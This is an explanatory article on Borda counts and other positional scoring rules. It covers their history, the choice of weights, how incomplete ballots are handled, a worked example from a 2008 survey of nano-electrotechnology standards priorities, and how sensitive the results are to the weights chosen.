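# How rankings are turned into weighted scores, and where the scores mislead

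## From ranked ballots to point totals

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision or one common ordering. Often those preferences are rankings, with each voter, judge or survey respondent putting the same alternatives in order. A simple way to combine the rankings is to give points to each place, add up each alternative's points, and list the alternatives from the highest total to the lowest. The best-known version is the Borda count, in which points fall by one at every rank. With five alternatives, a first place earns five points, a second place four, and a last place one.

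Slovenia elects two members of its parliament this way, and American baseball chooses its Most Valuable Players by a variant with extra points for first place, as Fox and Bruyns note in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025). Technical committees use the same arithmetic to turn a survey of experts into a list of priorities. Adding the points always produces an order, however badly the rankings disagree, so readers of such a list need to know what the totals include and what they omit.

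The churchman and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa proposed a detailed point-count system for electing the king in *De concordantia catholica* (1433/34), and in 1451 he promoted a slightly amended form for church offices, according to Hägele and Pukelsheim. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, arrived at the method independently three centuries later. His memoir appears in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, but the Academy's minutes, which Brian reproduces in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (2008), show that he read it on 21 July 1784, a week after the marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, had announced his own book on voting. Borda claimed to have presented the ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a trace of that earlier paper. Pierre-Simon Laplace later started from the same kind of ballot in *A Philosophical Essay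 on Probabilities*. He imagined giving each voter an urn with infinitely many balls, enough to express every shade of merit, and his probabilistic reasoning provided a second justification for evenly spaced points.

### Profile, weights and rank total

Suppose that n voters each rank the same m alternatives, without ties. The full collection of their rankings is the *profile*. The *weights*, or score vector, are the points w₁, w₂, …, wₘ for first place, second place and so on down to last. They may stay level from one place to the next, but they never rise as the rank gets worse. For any alternative a, let nₖ(a) be the number of rankings that put a in place k. The *rank total* of a is then

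S(a) = w₁n₁(a) + w₂n₂(a) + … + wₘnₘ(a),

or, in shorter notation, S(a) = Σₖ wₖnₖ(a).

A *scoring rule* gives each rank a fixed weight and orders the alternatives by the total weight they receive across all ballots. The Borda count is the scoring rule whose weights fall by the same amount at every rank. Plurality, the ordinary election in which each voter names one candidate, is also a scoring rule, with a weight of 1 for first place and 0 for every other place.

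Someone who has the m counts for each alternative can compute the totals under any weights without seeing the ballots. But the counts don't show which placements occurred together on the same ballot, so two quite different electorates can produce identical counts.

### Borda's twenty-one voters

Borda's complaint was against plurality, and he made it with an election of 21 voters and three candidates. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, give it in a simple form:

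| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality, with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C. But the other 13 voters prefer both B and C to A, so A would lose to either one head to head by 13 to 8. An alternative that loses every head-to-head majority comparison is a *Condorcet loser*. B also beats C, by 15 to 6. An alternative that beats every other one head to head, as B does, is a *Condorcet winner*.

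Now give 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

- A: 8 × 2 = 16
- B: 7 × 2 + (8 + 6) × 1 = 28
- C: 6 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 19

B wins and A comes last. Borda explained the plurality result by saying that B and C had split the 13 voters who preferred both to A. He compared them to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

The ballots in Borda's memoir differ from this version in a way that changes the winner. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda first says only that A, B and C have 8, 7 and 6 supporters and that the supporters of B and C all put A last. He leaves open how A's eight supporters order the other two. When he later fills in the ballots, seven of the eight put C second and one puts B second. The totals are then A 16, B 21 and C 26, so C wins, and C is also the Condorcet winner. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, points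 out that Borda never remarked on C's head-to-head victories. Condorcet's summary of the memoir, at the front of the volume containing the memoir, has all eight put C second, for totals of 16, 20 and 27.

A has 16 points in all three versions. If x of A's eight supporters put B second, B has 20 + x points and C has 27 − x, so C wins when x is 3 or less and B wins when x is 4 or more. A plurality ballot does not record x. Borda's main argument was that voters who can write only one name cannot express their opinions of the other candidates, and those opinions may settle who should win.

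Borda also asked how many first places a candidate needs to be sure of winning the point count. He considered the worst case for A, in which every voter who does not put A first puts A last, and one rival, B, gets all the other first places and all the second places behind A. With E voters, y of them for A, and points of 3, 2 and 1, A scores 3y + (E − y) and B scores 3(E − y) + 2y. A is ahead only if y exceeds two thirds of E, so a bare majority of first places does not guarantee a win. Among the 21 voters, A needs at least 15. With m candidates the threshold is (m − 1)/m, which rises to three quarters with four candidates. Once there are as many candidates as voters, A needs every voter's first place to be sure of winning.

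### Points that give the same order

Borda counted 3, 2 and 1 where Doi and Nakamura count 2, 1 and 0. The choice makes no difference to the order. Multiply every weight by a positive number c and then add a constant d, so that place k earns cwₖ + d. The new total of a is

Σₖ (cwₖ + d)nₖ(a) = c·S(a) + d·Σₖ nₖ(a) = c·S(a) + d·n.

The last step holds because a appears exactly once on each of the n ballots, so its counts add up to n. Every alternative therefore gains the same d·n, and multiplying all the totals by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. In Borda's own example, the totals under 3, 2 and 1 are 37, 42 and 47, each 21 more than under 2, 1 and 0. Borda used one unknown for the merit of a last place and another for each step up, noted that both could take any value, and set both to 1 for convenience.

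Only the relative sizes of the differences in points between places matter, so any useful set of weights can be rescaled to give 1 for first place and 0 for last, as Doi and Nakamura do. With three alternatives, only the weight for second place is then left to choose. A weight of 0 gives plurality, and ½ gives the Borda count.

Percentage differences between published totals are meaningless because the constant added to every score is arbitrary. C's 47 points are 27% more than A's 37, but scoring the same ballots 2, 1 and 0 gives C 62.5% more than A. The 10-point gap is the same in both counts, and readers can interpret it if they know the number of points between adjacent ranks and the number of voters.

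### Borda totals as head-to-head votes

With weights running from m − 1 down to 0, a Borda total has a second reading. An alternative in place k has m − k others below it on that ballot, and m − k is exactly the number of points it earns there. Each point therefore stands for one opponent that one voter ranks lower. Adding over all the ballots, and grouping the points by opponent, gives

S(a) = Σ_b (number of voters who prefer a to b),

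where b runs over all the opponents of a. The Borda total is the number of votes a would collect in all its head-to-head contests together. In the version of the example with B as winner, B's 28 is 13 votes against A plus 15 against C. C's 19 is 13 against A plus 6 against B, and A's 16 is 8 against each.

Borda proved this for three candidates by counting places. A candidate with y first places, x second places and z third places scores 3y + 2x + z. Since y + x + z equals the number of voters, E, the score is also 2y + x + E. Each first place brings two head-to-head votes, each second place one and each third place none, so 2y + x is the candidate's head-to-head total, and E is the same for every candidate. Barnett, who corrects two misprints in the original figures, writes the totals this way: 37 = 16 + 21, 42 = 21 + 21 and 47 = 26 + 21. Borda thought the two procedures equally good in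 principle but preferred ranked ballots because the number of head-to-head contests grows quickly, from three for three candidates to 28 for eight.

The identity concerns total votes, so it does not directly show how many contests a candidate won. A candidate can collect many votes by winning some contests by large margins and still lose another narrowly. The rank counts also do not determine the result of each contest. If three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each candidate has one first, one second and one third place. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the three voters instead rank them A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A, the rank counts are the same but all three majorities are reversed.

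Ordering alternatives by Borda total, highest first, always gives the same list as ordering them by mean rank, lowest first. Under points of m down to 1, place k earns m + 1 − k, so an alternative's total divided by the number of voters is m + 1 minus its mean rank.

### Ballots that leave places blank

All of this assumes that voters rank every candidate. Many voters rank only two or three, and some election rules limit how many they can rank. Minneapolis, for instance, lets voters rank at most three candidates for city council. The scoring rule must then set how many points unranked candidates get and how many points each ranked place is worth on an incomplete ballot.

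Fox and Bruyns distinguish three treatments. The *untreated* Borda count pays full points for the ranked places and zero for the rest. The *modified* Borda count starts from the number of places the voter filled in, so that a ballot with k names gives its first choice k points. The *averaged* Borda count, which they credit to Michael Dummett, pays full points for the ranked places and shares the leftover points equally among the unranked candidates. For a ballot that ranks two of six candidates the results are:

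| Treatment | First choice | Second choice | Each of the four unranked | Points on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Modified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Averaged | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 21 |

The 2.5 is the average of the points for the four empty places, (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4. The short ballot therefore totals 21 points, the same as a complete ballot. Averaging is the only treatment that makes these totals equal.

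The choice affects how people are likely to vote as well as how officials count. Under the untreated rule, a voter who names only a favourite gives that candidate a six-point lead over everyone else, the largest the ballot allows. If enough voters do this, the election turns into a plurality vote. The modified rule cuts the lead to one point, which rewards voters for ranking more candidates. Fox and Bruyns object that this presses people to rank candidates they cannot tell apart. They favour averaging, which gives a lone favourite a three-point lead over each of the others. Averaging assumes that a blank means no preference among the missing names, but officials cannot tell from a blank whether the voter dislikes the candidate or has never heard of them.

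Five ballots that Fox and Bruyns construct are enough to show the effect. Two voters name only A, two rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, B, A. Three of the five put A last, so A is the Condorcet loser. With points of 3, 2 and 1, the totals are:

| Treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Modified | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Averaged | 9 | 11 | 10 |

A wins under the untreated count and finishes last under the other two.

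Incomplete ballots also break the rule that adding a constant to every place's points makes no difference. If the untreated method counts 2, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 1, the totals become A 4, B 5 and C 4, and B wins. Subtracting a point from each place no longer lowers every total equally, because B and C had no points to lose on the two ballots that left them out. Under averaging, the constant again makes no difference, because the unranked candidates' points change by the same amount. Describing the method only as "Borda count" when ballots are incomplete therefore omits a detail that can decide the winner.

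### A survey of 459 respondents

A 2008 survey provides a full set of real rank counts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology, had a new technical committee on nano-electrotechnologies and too few resources to write every standard at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the consulting firm Energetics worked with the committee to survey people in the field about what should come first. *Priorities for Standards and Measurements to Accelerate Innovations in Nano-Electrotechnologies* (Bennett, Andres and colleagues, 2009) reports the results.

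The questionnaire was online from 10 May to 15 December 2008. It asked respondents to rank the items on five lists, with 1 as the highest priority and no ties or omissions. The software showed each respondent the items in a random order, so that no item had the advantage of always appearing at the top. More than 600 people responded, and the analysis includes only the 459, from 45 countries, who completed every question. This avoids blank rankings but leaves out people who did not finish.

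The 459 respondents were volunteers, and Bennett and colleagues did not reweight them to match any wider population. The United States accounted for 174 of them, and more than 70% of the respondents did or managed research and development. The totals describe this group's priorities and are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

One of the lists held eight "cross-cutting technologies". The committee had started with fifteen applications, judged them too many for a survey, and reworked them into two lists of eight with less overlap. The table shows how many respondents ranked each technology in each place, then its Borda total, with 8 points for first place down to 1 for eighth.

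| Technology | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 100 | 94 | 60 | 49 | 51 | 45 | 34 | 26 | 2,496 |
| Fabrication tools | 109 | 61 | 66 | 52 | 47 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 2,387 |
| Nano-electromechanical systems | 59 | 71 | 59 | 58 | 65 | 45 | 46 | 56 | 2,156 |
| Performance assessment | 55 | 54 | 58 | 57 | 57 | 61 | 60 | 57 | 2,039 |
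| Analytical equipment | 30 | 57 | 54 | 70 | 80 | 74 | 58 | 36 | 2,007 |
| Environment, health and safety | 71 | 40 | 45 | 39 | 48 | 54 | 66 | 96 | 1,895 |
| Instrumentation | 13 | 39 | 58 | 73 | 60 | 71 | 84 | 61 | 1,772 |
| Optical technologies | 22 | 43 | 59 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 71 | 83 | 1,772 |

For Sensors the sum is

An option's point total is found by multiplying the number of votes it received at each rank by the points for that rank, then adding the results. If first place earns 8 points, second place 7, and so on down to 1 for eighth, an option with 100, 94, 60, 49, 51, 45, 34 and 26 votes at those ranks scores 800 + 658 + 360 + 245 + 204 + 135 + 68 + 26 = 2,496 points.

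The other seven totals also match the published table. Each respondent assigns 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 points, so the eight totals must add up to 459 × 36 = 16,524, and they do. Instrumentation and Optical technologies tie at 1,772, although the table lists them as seventh and eighth.

The totals correspond to mean ranks of about 3.56 for Sensors and 3.80 for Fabrication tools across the 459 respondents, so the lead of 109 points is roughly a quarter of a place per respondent. Subtracting 459 from the Sensors total gives the number of votes it won in head-to-head contests with the other seven options, which was 2,037 of a possible 3,213, or 63%. Fabrication tools won 60%. The table does not show how the two fared against each other, because that requires the individual ballots. Fabrication tools would have come top on first places alone, by 109 to 100.

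## How the weights are chosen

Bennett and colleagues scored the nano-electrotechnology survey with equal steps. They warned that a scale that gave more weight to first places could put Fabrication tools ahead of Sensors, but they did not work out how much more weight that would take. Organisations that rank by points use many such scales, and researchers have proposed several ways of deriving one.

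### The main families

The table compares eight scales for a list of ten alternatives, with each scale multiplied so that first place earns 100. The last column gives the drop from first to second place as a share of the total drop from first to tenth. Adding a constant to every weight would change the other columns but not this share.

| Scale | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | First step |
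|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (Borda) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| Eurovision | 100 | 83 | 67 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 18% |
| Quadratic | 100 | 80 | 63 | 48 | 35 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| Formula One | 100 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 29% |
| Rank-order centroid | 100 | 66 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 35% |
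| Baseball | 100 | 64 | 57 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 38% |
| Geometric (halving) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Harmonic | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 56% |

Every scale below the first row is *top-heavy*, meaning its scores drop more between neighboring ranks near first place than near last. Plurality is the extreme case, since the entire drop is between first and second place.

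Harmonic weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and Nauru uses them to elect its parliament. Geometric weights fall by a constant ratio. Fox and Bruyns propose a scale that halves at each place, giving 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points for six candidates. In both scales, the gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and last. A candidate who rises from second to first on one ballot and drops from second to last on another therefore gains points overall. The scales differ more in the lower places, where halving leaves almost no difference in points between eighth and tenth.

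Fox and Bruyns give two reasons for making a scale top-heavy. They think a voter's choice between the top two candidates matters more than the choice between any lower pair. A larger first step also makes a candidate with a majority of first places less likely to lose, and such losses are the most common complaint about the Borda count. They say a top-heavy scale may also let voters manipulate more elections. Their milder quadratic scale has steps that shrink by one point at a time, so six candidates earn 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1.

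Contest organisers use their own scales, which usually give points to only some of the competitors. Baseball's ten-place award ballot gives 14, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, which is the Borda count with four extra points for first place. In the Eurovision Song Contest, juries and viewers in each country award 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. Formula One motor racing adopted 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 in 2010. Llamazares and Peña (2013), in *Aggregating preferences rankings with variable weights*, note that Sebastian Vettel won that year's championship ahead of Fernando Alonso. Alonso would have won with the same race results on the scale used in motorcycle racing, which begins 25, 20, 16, 13, 11, 10 and gives points to fifteen places.

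Rank-order centroid weights come from decision analysis. With m alternatives, the weight for place k is

wₖ = (1/m) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/m).

The centroid weights fall by 1/(mk) from place k to the next, so the steps shrink in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Nauru's weights themselves follow that sequence, which makes Nauru's scale much more top-heavy than the centroid scale.

### Deriving weights from strength of preference

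A scale can also come from an assumption about how much voters value the alternatives in each place. Suppose each voter attaches a number, called a *utility*, to each alternative, and the group wants the alternative with the highest total utility. The ballots show only the order of each voter's utilities, but if we assume how utilities are distributed, we can calculate the average utility of a voter's first choice, second choice and so on, written u₁, u₂, …, uₘ.

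Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, proved that these averages are the best weights when every utility is an independent draw from the same distribution. The argument is short. If nₖ(a) voters put alternative a in place k, its expected total utility, given the ballots, is

u₁n₁(a) + u₂n₂(a) + … + uₘnₘ(a).

This is a rank total with the u's as weights. No other method that uses only the rankings can choose an alternative with a higher expected total.

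If the utilities of m alternatives are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely, they divide the interval into m + 1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has the same average length, 1/(m + 1). For four alternatives, the expected utilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These fall in equal steps, so the best scoring rule is the Borda count.

Now suppose that utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Let the mean be 1. The smallest of m such draws averages 1/m. The exponential distribution has no memory: given that the other m − 1 draws exceed the smallest, the amounts by which they exceed it are again exponential with mean 1. The next gap therefore averages 1/(m − 1), the one after it 1/(m − 2), and the gap between the second-highest draw and the highest averages 1. Adding the gaps from the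 bottom up gives

uₖ = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/m,

which is m times the centroid weight. For four alternatives the expected utilities are about 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Dividing by 4 gives the centroid weights, 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06.

Apesteguia and colleagues show that this pattern is general. If higher utilities are less common than lower ones throughout the range, the best weights have larger steps near first place. If they are more common, the larger steps are near last place, because a voter who likes nearly everything feels strongly mainly about the worst options. With a bell-shaped distribution, the steps are larger at both ends. For five alternatives with normally distributed utilities, the four steps are about 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67 standard deviations.

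Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978) introduces a measure that helps to show how much depends on getting the distribution right. The *effectiveness* of a voting system is the average gain in total utility from electing its winner instead of a candidate picked at random, as a share of the largest possible gain. For a very large electorate with independent, uniform utilities and m candidates, Weber's formulas are √(m/(m + 1)) for the Borda count and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality, as transcribed in endolith's *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*. With three candidates, the Borda count is 86.6% effective and plurality 75.0%. With ten, the figures are 95.3% and 49.8%, and as the number of candidates grows they approach 100% and zero.

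One of Weber's systems did slightly better than the Borda count with three candidates, at 87.5%. It lets each voter vote either for one candidate or against one. The voter's choice depends on whether the middle candidate's utility is closer to the best candidate's or the worst candidate's, so the ballots contain some information about strength of preference that rankings lack.

For exponential utilities and four alternatives, the same large-electorate calculation gives an effectiveness of 79.9% for centroid weights, 77.5% for equal steps and 72.2% for plurality. If utilities are uniform instead, equal steps reach 89.4% and centroid weights 86.7%. An analyst who chooses wrongly between centroid weights and equal steps therefore loses less than three percentage points on average, although the choice may well change the winner of a close vote.

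The weights also depend on what the group wants to maximise. Apesteguia and colleagues consider a group that judges each alternative by the utility of its least satisfied voter, and another that looks only at its most satisfied voter. They find approximate weights for both cases by replacing the distribution of utilities at each rank with an exponential one. For four alternatives and uniform utilities, their formulas give these results, rescaled to run from 1 to 0:

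| Aim | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the least satisfied voter | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the most satisfied voter | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

A committee that wants to avoid outcomes some members find intolerable has a reason to put the largest gap between weights at the bottom of the list, but most published scales put it at the top.

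All these derivations assume that no alternative is generally more popular than another, which is false in many surveys. If the 459 nano-electrotechnology respondents had drawn their utilities independently from one distribution, each of the eight technologies would have received about 57 first places, but Sensors received 100 and Instrumentation 13. When popularity differs this much, the average utility behind a second place may depend on which alternative holds it, so a single weight for second place is an approximation. The derivations also assume that utilities are comparable between voters, which cannot be checked from rankings.

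### What simulations say about centroid weights

Decision analysts needed the centroid for a different problem, which was scoring options on several criteria when the decision-maker knows the criteria's order of importance but not their exact weights. Any list of weights that never rises and adds up to 1 is consistent with that order. For four criteria, every such list is a mixture of four extreme ones: (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The centroid is the average of these four, so its first weight is (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4, or about 0.52. When ballots are scored with these lists, the first three amount to counting how many voters place an alternative first, in their top two and in their top three, respectively. The fourth gives every alternative the same total.

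In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, Barron and Barrett (1996) compared three published formulas for turning an order of importance into weights. They generated "true" weights and checked the formulas against them. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* credits this approach with introducing systematic simulation to the field. All three formulas were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the centroid was the most accurate.

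The design of such simulations favours the centroid. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, explains that they draw the true weights at random from the set of all non-rising lists, and the centroid is the centre of that set. For any set, scores based on the centre have the smallest average squared error. The simulations therefore support the centroid only if all non-rising lists are equally plausible to begin with.

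The centre moves if the analyst narrows the set of allowed weights. With five places, the ordinary centroid gives first place a weight of 0.46. If the analyst allows only lists in which no step between weights is larger than the one above it, and the last weight is no larger than the last step, the centre gives first place 0.58. Llamazares shows that the ordinary centroid is the average of this second centre, which represents a typical top-heavy scale, and the equal-step weights of the Borda count, which give first place 0.33.

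The weights people give seem to be flatter than centroid weights. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights from decision-makers. A formula that adds harmonic and equal-step weights together came closest on average. A geometric scale in which each weight is 0.716 times the one above did as well on three of the four measures, and equal steps generally came next. For five places, the two leading formulas give first place about 0.38 and 0.35 of the total, compared with 0.46 for the centroid. The decision-makers were weighting criteria such as cost or safety, so their answers are only indirect evidence of how much more a voter values a first choice than a second.

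### When every scale gives the same order

Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference to which of two alternatives comes out ahead, and the rank counts are enough to check this. Let Nₖ(a) be the number of voters who place alternative a in their top k. Llamazares and Peña call these figures *cumulative standings*. A rank total can be rewritten in terms of them:

S(a) = (w₁ − w₂)N₁(a) + (w₂ − w₃)N₂(a) + … + (wₘ₋₁ − wₘ)Nₘ₋₁(a) + wₘn.

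An alternative's score on a ballot can be built up from the differences between consecutive weights. Each alternative starts with wₘ, the weight for last place. It gains wₘ₋₁ − wₘ if it is in the top m − 1, another wₘ₋₂ − wₘ₋₁ if it is in the top m − 2, and so on. These amounts add up to wₖ for an alternative in place k.

The last term is the same for every alternative, so the difference between the totals of a and b is the sum of a's leads over b, Nₖ(a) − Nₖ(b), each multiplied by the step at that cut-off. No step is negative, so if a has at least as many top-k rankings as b for every k, b can never finish ahead. If a also has more at some cut-off where the weights drop, a finishes ahead. Conversely, if b has more top-k rankings than a for even one k, b finishes ahead on a scale that gives one point to each of the top k places and nothing below.

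For the top two technologies in the survey, the cumulative counts are:

| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Top 6 | Top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 100 | 194 | 254 | 303 | 354 | 399 | 433 |
| Fabrication tools | 109 | 170 | 236 | 288 | 335 | 375 | 415 |
| Lead for Sensors | −9 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 18 |

When every step is one point, the leads add up to the 109-point gap in the published totals. Fabrication tools can win only if the first step is large enough for its nine votes there to outweigh Sensors' gains at the other six cut-offs.

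Bennett and colleagues were right that other weights could put Fabrication tools ahead of Sensors, but few scales in actual use are top-heavy enough to do it. Sensors stays ahead under harmonic weights (205.1 to 201.8), centroid weights, and weights that halve at each place. With geometric weights, Fabrication tools moves ahead only when each weight is less than about 29% of the one above it. Baseball adds a 4-point bonus for first place, but Fabrication tools would need a bonus of at least 13 points on top of the usual 8. With a bonus of 12, Sensors still wins by one point.

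The rank of Environment, health and safety depends much more on the weights. It had 71 first places, the third most, and 96 last places, the most of any item. With equal steps it comes sixth. Centroid weights raise it to fifth, and harmonic weights to fourth, with 155.8 points against 152.8 for Performance assessment. Counting only first places puts it third. A scale that separates only last place from the rest puts it at the bottom.

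Eight technologies make 28 pairs, and the test settles 18 of them. For example, Sensors beats every technology except Fabrication tools under any weights that distinguish between places and never give a lower place more than a higher one. Five of the ten unsettled pairs include Environment, health and safety.

An analyst who rules out scales with larger steps between lower ranks can settle the order of more pairs. An alternative then cannot finish behind another if the running sums of its leads are never negative. Only four pairs can still change order: Sensors with Fabrication tools, and Environment, health and safety with each of Nano-electromechanical systems, Performance assessment and Analytical equipment. Readers can check this from the published rank counts, which is a good reason for a survey to print them with the totals.

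### Taking the weights from the ballots

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a scale by deriving it from the ballots. In 1990 Cook and Kress proposed giving each candidate the weights most favourable to that candidate. Their method borrows from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations. For each candidate, it finds the weights that maximise that candidate's total, provided that the weights never rise from a higher rank to a lower one and that no candidate's total under them exceeds 1. A candidate who reaches 1 could win under some permitted scale.

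Cook and Kress illustrated the method with 20 voters who each rank four of six candidates:

| Place | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

C and D have the most first places, and B has the most places in the top two. All three can therefore reach a score of 1, which leaves them tied, and such ties are common with this method.

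To break them, Cook and Kress required a minimum gap between consecutive weights, and also between the last weight and zero, and then made the gaps as large as possible. But Llamazares and Peña point out that, once the gaps are at their maximum, the winners are those of an ordinary scoring rule, which applies the same weights to every candidate. The analyst determines that rule by deciding how the minimum gap changes from place to place, which is as arbitrary as choosing the weights directly. With equal gaps, the weights fall in equal steps, and B wins with 43 points to D's 40. Gaps in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ give the centroid weights, and D wins. If the gaps shrink faster, as 1, ½, ⅙ and 1/24, C wins.

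Llamazares and Peña describe a more serious defect in several later methods of this kind. Two candidates can swap order because other candidates' ranks change, even though their own results stay the same. They show this with an early version of their own method, which sets the minimum gap as large as the results of all six candidates allow. With the ballots above, B scores 1.387 and D 1.340. They then alter the counts for A, E and F only, leaving E with one third place and four fourth places. This lowers the largest permitted gap, and D moves ahead of B by 1.407 to 1.399.

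The winner can change in the same way. Llamazares examines a method by Wang, Chin and Yang that applies the same weights to every candidate, chosen to make the lowest total score as high as possible. With all six candidates included, D wins. The weights are harmonic in this case because E has no first places and needs points from lower places. B beats A, E and F under any permitted weights, so none of those three can win. But if the analyst removes them and keeps the other candidates' counts unchanged, the weights become 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and C wins with 4.5 points to 4.4 each for B and D.

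Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, because each candidate's total then depends only on how many ballots rank that candidate in each place. Under the Borda count, a third candidate can still affect the order of two others, but only by changing their places on some ballots.

Optimisation can also produce several equally good sets of weights. Llamazares gives an example with 30 voters in which one optimal set makes A and B joint winners and another makes A and E joint winners. The result the analyst reports may depend on which set the software happens to return.

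Llamazares and Peña avoid the defect by scoring each candidate using only that candidate's own counts. In its simplest form, without minimum gaps, their method ranks candidates by the largest value of Nₖ/k, the number of top-k places divided by k. A candidate with more than half the first places always wins, because no rival's value can exceed half the number of voters. In one of their examples, nine voters all put D second, and five of them put A first. The Borda count elects D by 18 points to A's 17, while their method elects A by 5 to 4.5. However, the method still judges each candidate by a different cut-off, which some voters may find hard to accept.

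Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing the method that gives the most consistent results across different groups of the voters. They split the voters at random into two groups, apply each method to both, and compare the resulting orders. Each pair of alternatives ranked in opposite ways counts as one disagreement. A pair tied in one or both orders counts as half, so that a method can't appear consistent just by producing ties. After many random splits, they choose the method with the fewest disagreements on average. The candidates can include every possible scoring rule, in which case a program searches for the best weights. Deciding whether any scoring rule makes two given halves agree completely is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all large cases. The search therefore aims for good weights, which may not be the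 best.

Higher agreement between halves went with greater accuracy when Berker and colleagues generated artificial rankings from a known true order. For each of their two statistical models, the method designed for that model came closest to the true order and also produced the highest agreement between halves. They also tested the approach on reviews of 1,635 proposals for a large radio telescope, each ranked by ten reviewers. There, equal steps gave very similar levels of agreement to the best weights their program could find.

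For Formula One, by contrast, Berker and colleagues found that both changes of points scale between 1991 and 2018 increased agreement between random halves of a season's races. The recent scales also did better than the Borda count. Specially fitted weights did slightly better still, but they had an advantage because the program chose them to minimise the same disagreement that the comparison measured.

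High agreement does not show that an order is right, because if a survey reaches mostly one kind of respondent, two random halves will share the same bias and may agree closely. The approach also makes the weights depend on everyone's ballots, so voters cannot know the weights when they rank. A voter who moves a candidate up may even cause a switch to a method under which that candidate does worse. Berker and colleagues prove that no selection procedure can avoid this risk if it treats all voters alike and reverses its choice of weights when every voter's ranking is reversed. Such cases were rare in their experiments.

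## What medians, quartiles and agreement statistics add

A rank total reduces an alternative's placements to one number, whatever the weights. Survey reports often add the median rank, with quartiles to show how much the responses vary. Bennett and colleagues did this for all 34 items in the nano-electrotechnology survey. They ordered the items by Borda total but preferred the median as the measure of a typical rank, because ranks are ordinal. A respondent who ranks eight technologies doesn't indicate whether the gap between first and second is as large as the gap between fifth and sixth.

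### What the mean and the median minimise

The mean and the median are both values that lie as close as possible to all the responses, but they measure closeness differently. Fujishige and Nakada (2026), in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*, show that every scoring rule minimises squared distance. Write ballot i as a list of scores pᵢ, with one score for each alternative, and look for the list x with the smallest total squared distance to the n ballots. If p̄ is the average of the ballots' lists, then

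Σᵢ‖x − pᵢ‖² = n‖x − p̄‖² + Σᵢ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. The last term does not depend on x, so the total is smallest when x equals p̄. Each entry of p̄ is an alternative's rank total divided by n, so p̄ puts the alternatives in the order of their totals.

This holds for any weights. It also holds if x must be a possible ballot, because the ballot closest to p̄ gives the largest weight to the alternative with the highest average, the next largest to the one with the second-highest average, and so on.

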